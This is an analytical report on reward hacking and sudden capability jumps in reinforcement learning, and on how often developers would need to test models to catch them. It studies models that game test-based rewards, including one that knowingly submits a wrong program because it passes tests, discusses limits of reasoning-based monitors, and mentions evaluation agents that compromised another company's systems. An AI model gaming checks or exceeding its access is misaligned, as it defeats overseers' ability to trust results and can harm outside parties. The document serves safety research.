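EleutherAI tried to measure exploits before they were common enough to appear in ordinary samples. Its method, importance sampling, starts with a copy of the model that the group has fine-tuned on exploits. The copy writes reasoning that often leads to an exploit. The group gives the first words of that reasoning to the original model and lets it continue. Each exploit that results then counts in proportion to

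(probability that the original model writes the opening) / (probability that the copy writes it)

Suppose the copy uses a particular opening once in 10 attempts, while the original model uses it once in 10,000. Suppose also that half of the original model's continuations from that opening lead to an exploit. The weight is the ratio of the two frequencies, 0.001, so this opening adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.005%, to the estimated exploit rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 20,000 attempts to find one such exploit.

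EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B, which it trained to exploit through supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first three estimates were between 60 and about 100,000 times too low, and the last is not a valid probability. The early estimates relied on one to ten successful exploits with very uneven weights. The method also looked for deliberate exploits, while most early ones were accidental. The reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

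The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Using only the first few checkpoints, EleutherAI ranked 16 combinations of model and exploit type by how quickly the estimate was rising. All six that later passed a 10% exploit rate ranked above the ten that didn't. However, eight of those ten came from models trained on other data, so the test mostly separated models that were learning exploits from models that were not. Predicting which exploits will emerge within one reinforcement-learning run would be harder.

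The accidental early exploits are compatible with Beigi and colleagues' results. At step 40, their model was already returning an object that compares as equal to anything, but in its reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the program was wrong and submitted it because it would pass the tests. A model can therefore use an exploit by accident, then come to understand it, and only later use it often. Searching the model's reasoning for an intention to cheat could miss the first cases.

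### Exploits that nobody has listed

All these methods depend on knowing the exploits in advance. Lyu and colleagues need a detector for each pattern, and SimHack needs labelled hacks from earlier runs. The PRIME score uses a fixed set of programs that cheat in known ways. EleutherAI tested exploit types that its model had not trained on, but fine-tuned the copy on examples of those types.

Better use of the training logs can't fully solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a record that contains every prompt, response, reward and weight update. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another. If the scorer gives the same rewards in both cases, training proceeds the same way and the records have the same distribution. An alarm based only on the record would therefore go off equally often in both.

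Unlisted exploits may still be detectable, because this proof assumes that the scorer's verdicts are the only information anyone has about correctness. A person can get other information by reading a program and seeing that it returns a fixed list of answers, or by running a hidden set of tests. Moya and colleagues propose independently checking whether some accepted answers are correct.

A team could use the same kind of check to measure exposure to exploits that nobody has listed. Before training, it would sample the starting policy, pick out answers that the scorer accepts but a more reliable check rejects, and group them by how they pass. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, its starting rate is probably below 0.075%. That may not be low enough to rule it out, since the exploit in Wong and colleagues' runs started at a rate only slightly higher. The method would also miss exploits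 that the model can produce only after some training.

### Larger models

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure on a single policy with 1.5 billion weights. Sampling a larger policy is straightforward, but the timing formula would have to be refitted. SimHack's predictions carried over from a model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 4 billion, about seven times as large. R1-Zero is nearly 170 times as large as the 4-billion-weight model.

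Results from a small model can also be falsely reassuring. When Beigi and colleagues trained models of different sizes, the final hacking rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion weights, 48% for 7 billion and 65% for 14 billion. A simulator fitted only to runs of the smallest model would have had few examples of hacking to fit. PRIME scores also aren't directly comparable between models. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 82%, higher than the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's 78%, but hacked only 48% of the time.

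Larger judges can have flaws too. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge with 35 billion weights, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems but rejected nearly all the other patterns. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same developer, never accepted "{" and accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems. A team that changes its judge would therefore have to measure exposure again.

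## Are the changes sharper than those in pretraining?

On a single task that a model almost never solves, reinforcement learning probably produces sharper gains than pretraining does. Across a whole run, there is little sign of a difference, and pretraining also has abrupt changes. No study appears to have compared how sharply an ordinary language model improves in the two stages on the same tasks with the same measure, so this comparison relies on separate experiments.

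### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Next-token training corrects the model on every token of a 1,000-token solution, even if the model could never have written that solution itself. RLVR gives a rollout of the same length only one score.

The earlier one-number model shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a logit z sets the success probability p, but that the training data now contains the correct answer and the model learns to predict it. The loss is −ln p, which pushes z up at a speed of 1 − p. The success probability then grows as

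dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

This equation has p where the one for reinforcement learning had p², because here the model learns from every example, while in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own successes. The table gives the ratio of climb time to waiting time for both equations.

| Success probability at the start | Ratio, learning from examples | Ratio, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
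| 0.1 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 | 0.027 |
| 0.00001 | 1.4 | 0.0003 |

If only a small share of the training text concerns the task, learning from examples slows by the same factor before and during the climb, so the ratio between the lengths of the two periods stays the same.

A jump on one kind of task is also more likely to show during reinforcement learning, because a run may concentrate on a few kinds of task, while pretraining covers a huge range of text.

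But the table also shows why performance doesn't jump in many runs. Developers usually choose tasks that the model can already solve some of the time, and a task it initially solves 10% of the time has a ratio of 3.4. Much of reinforcement learning's effect is to make existing behaviour more frequent, which need not involve a long wait. The average pass rate in the 100,000 GPU-hour run also rose smoothly.

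### Abrupt changes within pretraining

The best-known abrupt change in pretraining is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" comes up again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "A" and makes "B" more likely to come next. It relies on a component in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next one.

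Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the loss curve also has a bump. In that period, the models gained most of their in-context learning ability, meaning their ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. When the team changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is only correlational.

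Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. (A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.) This measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the change.

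If one model's change began at 2.5 billion tokens and ended at 5 billion, the ratio would be about 1. This figure is rough. The range may cover several models, each with a shorter change, which would lower the ratio. A model that already had a difference of 0.1 nats would have passed the 10% mark earlier, which would raise it. The change is very short compared with a modern run. If it came at the same point in Olmo 3's pretraining, it would be over within the first 0.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens.

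Experiments with small transformers show more clearly how induction heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a model had to choose the right label out of five, two of which appeared in its context. It first learned to guess between those two, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer by 19 numbers and finds that three of them grow large and together make up the induction head. Training only those three produced very similar results slightly faster.

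This suggests how training can produce a jump even when it corrects every token. As a rough picture, suppose three parts with strengths a, b and c help only when they work together, so their combined effect is a × b × c. The benefit of strengthening a is proportional to b × c, which is tiny while the other two are weak. If all three are equally strong, each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. This is the same kind of growth as the p² in reinforcement learning, but it comes from the structure of the network rather than rare rewards.

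Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) found two abrupt changes in quick succession in BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. First, some of its attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Then the model became much better at BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

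Both changes began during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps with every random seed the team used. Each step covered 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the fall took about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The fall started well after the 10,000-step warm-up, so the ratio for the attention heads is below 3. The ratio is probably much lower, because the heads' grammatical accuracy levelled off while the loss was still falling steeply.

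The team tested whether the first change caused the second by penalising attention between grammatically related words. When the penalty was applied throughout training, the heads didn't specialise and the model didn't acquire the more complex grammatical abilities. Without the penalty, both changes were abrupt even on continuous measures, though the team acknowledges that other optimizer settings might make them gradual.

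To date the changes, Chen and colleagues look for the step t with the sharpest upward bend in a score f:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. The formula finds the point where a rise speeds up most. Even a very smooth curve has such a point, so the formula can't show on its own that a gain was sudden.

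In a smaller study, the result depended on the measure used. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, a model with 3.6 million weights learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Several statistics of its output changed direction between epochs 230 and 250 of 600, which suggests a ratio of about 0.1. But its vocabulary of correct words grew quickly from about epoch 250 to epoch 400, a ratio of about 0.6, and the loss did not jump.

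Part of the suddenness may come from how the team generated and scored the text. The team counted a string of letters as correct only if it exactly matched a word in the training text. They also mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next character, so a slight change in the probabilities of two characters could change a whole word.

### Jumps between model sizes

These changes all took place during a training run, not between models of different sizes. Kendiukhov argues that jumps during training and jumps between model sizes are connected, because a model's pretraining loss predicts its abilities better than its size does. If an ability appears once the loss falls below a certain value, a large model should acquire it when its loss reaches that point during training.

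Even then, the ability could appear slowly, because the loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on. Suppose the loss is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.05, and a model goes from failing a task to solving it reliably while its loss falls by 5%. By the end of that fall, the model would have trained on about 2.8 times as many tokens as at the start. A curve that rises abruptly when plotted against loss can therefore rise fairly gradually when plotted against training steps.

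### Olmo 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Kou and colleagues made the closest comparison within one family of models by testing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at the end of each training stage.

| After this stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Training on long documents (base model) | 4.94 | 51.2% |
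| Zero-RL | 12.4 | 84.9% |

Mid-training produced the larger relative increase in the use of "wait", about a hundredfold, but added four uses per 1,000 tokens, while reinforcement learning added 12. The rate during reinforcement learning peaked at 17.0 per 1,000 tokens, 3.4 times the base rate. Accuracy rose by about 36 percentage points in mid-training and about 33 in reinforcement learning.

The size of the increase also depends on the sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes the model's choices less random, the base model wrote "wait" 5.1 times per 1,000 tokens and the final model 76.5 times. That is a 15-fold increase, compared with 2.5-fold at the standard temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that Kou and colleagues ran with worked examples in the prompt, the rate rose only from 0.03 to 0.22.

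Kou and colleagues tested only one checkpoint from mid-training, taken at the end of the stage after about 47,700 steps, so we can't tell how sharply either measure rose during it. The rise in "wait" could have taken 500 steps or all 47,700. It still easily passes the test of suddenness when counted from the start of pretraining, because the model almost never used "wait" during the first 5.9 trillion tokens of training, then acquired the word within the next 100 billion, a ratio of at most 0.017.

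That low ratio mostly reflects the worked reasoning that the Olmo team added to the mid-training data. Olmo 2 provides a partial comparison. Its 7-billion-weight base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the models that its developers trained from it never wrote the word. As with the new length limit in R1-Zero's run, the ratio doesn't distinguish the effects of a model's own learning dynamics from those of a decision by its developers. Moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning is also a developer decision, since it changes both the data and the objective.

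The rise during reinforcement learning was gradual by comparison. By step 400, the rate had risen about a quarter of the way to its peak, which it reached at step 1,900. If the rise was linear on each side of step 400, the ratio is about 9.

The jump in accuracy during mid-training probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. As with R1-Zero, some of the gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. The prompt for the reinforcement-learning series asks for the result on a separate last line that begins with "Answer:". Rescoring the pretraining checkpoint's responses leniently, or giving the checkpoint a few solved examples first, would help show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

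### When next-token training stalls

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that next-token training fails to teach in practice and reinforcement learning then teaches quickly. The model sees a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, called their parity. Changing any single bit flips the answer, and researchers believe that the number of examples needed to learn to compute the product in one step grows exponentially with the number of bits. Working step by step is easy, because the model only has to multiply a running product by the next bit.

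A share p of the training examples included every running product, and the rest included only the answer. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, small transformers still did no better than chance under greedy decoding after training on nearly 13 million examples. When the team switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% after very few more examples, and responses grew from one token to 50.

Next-token training had in fact already taught the model the step-by-step method. When the team sampled responses at random instead of using greedy decoding, the model wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. It guessed the rest. Its accuracy was therefore

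p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

or 62.5%, well above chance.

Greedy decoding hid the method because the model was more likely to stop after the first token than to continue. Every long solution starts with the first bit, and half of the short ones do by chance, so (1 + p)/2 of all responses start with it. Once the model has written the first bit, it should continue with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stop with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is therefore more likely only if p is above 1/3. With p = 0.25, greedy decoding always stops after one token, and the answer is right half the time. The team's experiments also showed a threshold of about 1/3.

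Reinforcement learning pushes the model over this threshold. In the simplest version, each round trains the model on its own correct responses, which include all the long ones and half of the short ones. If p is the share of long responses, each round raises it to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long response. For example, one round raises the share from 0.25 to 0.4. The next table starts from 0.01.

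| Round | Share of long responses | Accuracy, random sampling | Accuracy, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 54% | 50% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 50% |
| 6 | 39% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 100% |

Under greedy decoding, accuracy goes from chance to perfect between rounds 5 and 6, so the ratio of climb to wait is below 0.2. With random sampling, the ratio is about 1.7. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the doubling and the number of rounds needed for a simplified model made of linear predictors. Each round contains many weight updates, so rounds don't correspond to ordinary training steps.

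The result supports both sides of the argument. Reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy with a tiny fraction of the examples that next-token training would need, because it rewards the method that works, while next-token training only reproduces the mix of methods in the data. But it amplified a method the model had already learned, and much of the apparent jump comes from greedy decoding. When reinforcement learning started too early in pretraining, it sometimes failed even though responses became longer.

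Tsilivis and colleagues also saw jumps in both stages when they trained small models to multiply two numbers, again with a mixture of worked and answer-only examples. In some runs, accuracy under random sampling rose suddenly during next-token training to about the share of worked examples. When that share was small, greedy accuracy stayed near zero until reinforcement learning, then climbed rapidly. With seven-digit numbers and 10% worked examples, the models didn't learn the method during next-token training in any of the three runs, and reinforcement learning failed too.

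They found a similar pattern in a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with worked reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on worked reasoning. It kept improving after that, with solutions that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. They suggest that the first, steep rise recovered what fine-tuning had taught and that the later gains drew on pretraining.

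### The cases side by side

The ratio lets readers compare these changes with those in earlier sections, though several values are rough estimates or upper limits.

| Case | Stage | Ratio of climb to wait |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, Olsson and colleagues | Pretraining | About 1 |
| Grammatical attention, Chen and colleagues | Pretraining | Below 3 |
| "Wait" in Olmo 3, counted from the start of pretraining | Mid-training | At most 0.017, after a change of data |
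| "Wait" in Olmo 3 | Reinforcement learning | About 9 |
| HAS programming tasks | Reinforcement learning | About 0.1, if the climb took 45 steps |
| BouncingSim | Reinforcement learning | At most 0.5 |
| Secret word "silver", 58-step run | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 to 1 |
| Average pass rate, 100,000 GPU-hour run | Reinforcement learning | About 12 |

Apart from the change of data, the lowest ratios come from reinforcement learning on narrow sets of tasks, which is consistent with the one-number equations. But researchers chose to study most of these cases because they looked sudden, so the table is weak evidence of what is typical of either stage. The tasks and measures also differ from row to row.

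Counting compute instead of steps can change the ratio. BERT's steps all used about the same amount of compute because the sequence length was fixed. In reinforcement learning, responses often get longer as the model improves, so later steps use more compute. If each step during the climb on HAS used twice as much compute as each step before it, a ratio of 0.1 in steps would be 0.2 in compute.

A climb may take a similar amount of compute in the two stages. If the HAS attempts averaged 2,000 tokens and the climb took 45 steps, it used about 69 million tokens, compared with at least 2.6 billion for BERT's fall in loss. But the HAS model had about 36 times as many weights and had to generate its own training text, so by the usual rules of thumb both changes took around 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

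A direct comparison would need a task that a model can learn in either stage, frequent checkpoints, and the same continuous measure throughout. The parity task might be suitable if it used fewer bits. Tsilivis and colleagues found that next-token training alone eventually succeeds with 11 or 12 bits, so one could measure the ratio for both methods from the same starting model.

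## How often must a run be tested to catch a jump?

To see a jump happen, a team has to test the model while its score is climbing. If the climb lasts w steps, tests must be at most w steps apart to guarantee that one falls within it. If tests are d steps apart and d is greater than w, the chance of catching the climb is w/d, assuming nobody knows when it will start.

Suppose again that the climb on HAS took 45 steps after its 450-step plateau. Testing every 100 steps, as Khatri and colleagues did in their longest run, would have had a 45% chance of catching the climb partway. Testing every 15 steps, as was done for INTELLECT-3, would have placed three tests within the climb, enough to estimate its steepness roughly.

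Often a team only needs to know soon afterwards that the model has gained an ability. If tests start every d steps, the next one begins within d steps of the end of the climb, and after about d/2 on average, however short the climb is. Running the test adds to that delay. R1-Zero's training averaged about 53 steps an hour, so it would have advanced about 3,800 steps during a three-day assessment, more than a third of the run. At that pace, a 45-step climb takes 51 minutes. A team with slow tests has to either pause the run or accept results for a version of the model that it has since trained further.

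Finding out afterwards when a jump happened takes much less testing. Suppose a team tests every 500 steps, saves a checkpoint every 10, and finds that a score has gone from zero to nearly perfect between two tests. It can test the checkpoint halfway between them, then keep halving the remaining gap, locating the jump to within 10 steps after about six more tests. This works only if the team notices a difference between tests. Widely spaced tests might not show one if performance later collapses, as it did on REGEX.

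### What a row of failures leaves open

Frequent tests are of little use if each one is too small to detect a rare success. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 128 failures, the limit is 2.3%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success.

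Adding up failures on different tasks puts a tighter limit on the average success rate, but not on the rate for any single task. The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS problems, and these 12,800 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.02%. A rate of 2.3% on one problem and zero on the other 99 would give the same average, so the limit for any single problem still depends only on its own 128 attempts.

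The one-number growth equation roughly estimates how long such a result stays valid. The next table shows the shortest time before the model reaches a 10% success rate, if its current rate is at the limit. The rate then takes about 27 time units to climb from 10% to 90%.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate | Shortest wait for 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | None |
| 128 | 2.3% | 36 units |
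| 1,000 | 0.30% | 332 units |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3,340 units |

Ten times as many attempts therefore guarantee about ten times as much warning. After only 128 failures, the wait could be barely longer than the climb. The table can't be used to set a testing schedule, because its time units don't convert directly to training steps. It also leaves out GRPO's shorter waits and any help from other tasks.

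The limit applies only to the model as tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities, treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what users might get out of a model. OpenAI aims to test with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. It may need a separate version of the model for this, which would make testing many checkpoints more expensive. The method of choosing tokens also matters, as it did on the parity task.

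### What earlier warning costs

The cost of sampling is easy to estimate. As a share of the attempts that training itself generates, it is

test attempts / (steps between tests × rollouts per step)

The HAS runs used 768 rollouts per step, so a test with 12,800 attempts requires as much sampling as about 17 training steps. Running it every 45 steps would add 37% to the attempts the run generates, and running it every 15 steps would more than double them. Testing on ten problems instead of 100 would add only 11% at the 15-step spacing, but it would not measure performance on the other 90. For abilities that the training tasks exercise, the training log provides this information without extra sampling, but tests for dangerous abilities usually involve other tasks.

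Partial credit gives more information per attempt. If accuracy on each step of the ten-step task rises linearly from 0.50 to 1.00 over 500 updates, the average number of correct steps rises from 5.0 to 5.5 by update 50. With 128 attempts per test, that difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so a team would probably notice it. At that point only 0.25% of attempts are expected to solve the whole task, and 128 attempts have only a 28% chance of including a complete solution. The rate of complete solutions doesn't reach 10% until about update 295, so partial credit could give about 245 updates of warning.

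However, someone has to decide in advance what earns partial credit and then check each part. That is easy for a program with many test cases, but a cyberattack may require experts who can recognise useful intermediate steps. A model may also find a route that skips those steps.

A rise in partial credit is a good reason to look more closely, but a jump may not follow, as with PREPEND. A jump can also follow a flat score, as with HAS.

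Running a quick test at many checkpoints, and a slower one when the quick test shows a change, would limit the total testing effort. OpenAI divides its tests in a similar way. Its automated "scalable evaluations" have preset scores which indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or biology experiments in a laboratory, provide further evidence. Deep dives are too slow to repeat every 15 steps, so the automated tests would have to detect the first signs of a jump.

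### Intervals measured in compute

Early safety frameworks tied tests to the growth of training compute. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, required dangerous-capability tests at least once for every doubling of effective training compute, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if they were extra computing power.

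Whether such a rule would catch a jump depends on the ratio of climb to wait. If each test comes at g times the compute of the one before, a test is sure to fall within the climb only if the ratio is at least g − 1. For smaller ratios, the chance is ln(1 + ratio) / ln g. The next table assumes that tests come at every doubling of compute, counted from the start of the training stage, and that every step uses the same compute.

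| Case | Ratio of climb to wait | Tests during the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate, 100,000 GPU-hour run | About 12 | 3 or 4 |
| In-context learning in pretraining | About 1 | 1 |
| BouncingSim | At most 0.5 | At most a 58% chance of one |
| HAS, if the climb took 45 steps | About 0.1 | 14% chance of one |

On HAS, tests at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would show a success rate below 1% at step 256 and almost complete mastery at step 512.

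*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the doubling rule to the wider interval that Anthropic then used. It argued that in-context learning had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another dangerous ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. The interval does have to be shorter than the climb it is meant to catch, but this example comes from pretraining, and the HAS climb would take only a 10% increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

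A compute rule is even weaker if it counts compute from the start of pretraining. If compute were proportional to time, all the stages after the base model would add only about 19% to the total for Olmo 3's largest model. A rule that requires a test each time compute doubles would then require none between the start of fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. Effective compute could in principle correct for this by giving reinforcement learning extra weight, but the developer would have to know how much ability reinforcement learning adds before deciding when to test for that ability.

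OpenAI describes a related problem in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It says it moved to automated tests partly because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

### What OpenAI's rules require during training

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three developers' policies and found that they typically provided for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies differ in what triggers a test partway through a run.

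OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was still using the framework's capability thresholds in September 2026. The rules on testing scope mainly cover models that OpenAI plans to deploy. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. The rules set no testing interval in steps, compute or time, so there is no interval that reinforcement-learning compute could count towards.

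The framework also covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. That trigger is partly circular, because a developer usually learns of such an increase by testing.

The timing of tests matters most for Critical, the framework's highest level. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. If the model is tested only at the end of training, those safeguards could come too late.

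OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, models it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and will revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities. R1-Zero's run took just over eight days, so a six-month interval does little to catch a jump within a run. California's law counts computing power used for reinforcement learning only to determine which models it covers.

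OpenAI proposed a stricter condition on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI says it is still working on a framework.

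The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend tracking evaluation awareness, with thresholds for blocking further progress.

A condition for continuing a run works only if the run stops at certain points unless the condition is met. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, several senior leaders would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate the safety case would trigger a plan to pause training. The report mentions no regular interval for capability tests, so an unnoticed jump might not trigger any response.

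By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and reviews between stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates models at each stage and requires a safety review before a model can advance. But an entire reinforcement-learning run can take place within the research stage, so these reviews don't determine how often OpenAI tests checkpoints.

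OpenAI has also proposed a capability measure that developers could share. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using it alongside other evaluations to set thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

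Perplexity may be useful for comparing base models, but a base model's perplexity is already fixed when reinforcement learning starts. A threshold on it therefore couldn't trigger a test partway through the run, and the other evaluations would have to do that.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

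OpenAI disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to assess their behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models act as their developers intend.

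OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Later in September, OpenAI says, it again paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

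In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might already be at that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to a July incident in which its agents compromised systems at the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. The pauses were not a response to a jump that OpenAI had seen on a training curve. OpenAI used the two weeks to secure its training infrastructure, expand monitoring, and strengthen alignment training and the thresholds for it. A pause of that length would also give slow capability tests time to catch up with the run. At R1-Zero's pace, a run would otherwise complete about 17,600 steps in two weeks.

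It is sensible to test safeguards on smaller runs before a large one, but smaller runs give limited assurance about jumps. A shorter run may end during the plateau, and a smaller model may never acquire the ability. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its smaller-scale training used smaller models, shorter runs or both.

The dates of OpenAI's three statements record when the company reached its judgements, and none of the statements shows when in training Astra's ability rose. OpenAI spent the 25 days between "cannot rule out" and "meets the threshold" assessing Astra, which may have had the ability throughout. Likewise, the evaluations in early August may have found an ability that was only days old or one that was weeks old.

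The published scores compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than with earlier checkpoints of Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, the company also built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. This is strong evidence of a difference between the two models, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, since their pretraining data, size and much else may also differ. The case is therefore relevant to testing policy, but it doesn't show whether Astra's abilities improved suddenly.

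If OpenAI kept regular checkpoints from Astra's training, it could run the V8 test on them to find out whether the ability jumped. It would need several attempts at each of the 20 flaws, since one attempt at each would give only a coarse score. Giving partial credit for finding a way to trigger a flaw, even without a complete attack, would help show whether the ability had been building up beforehand.
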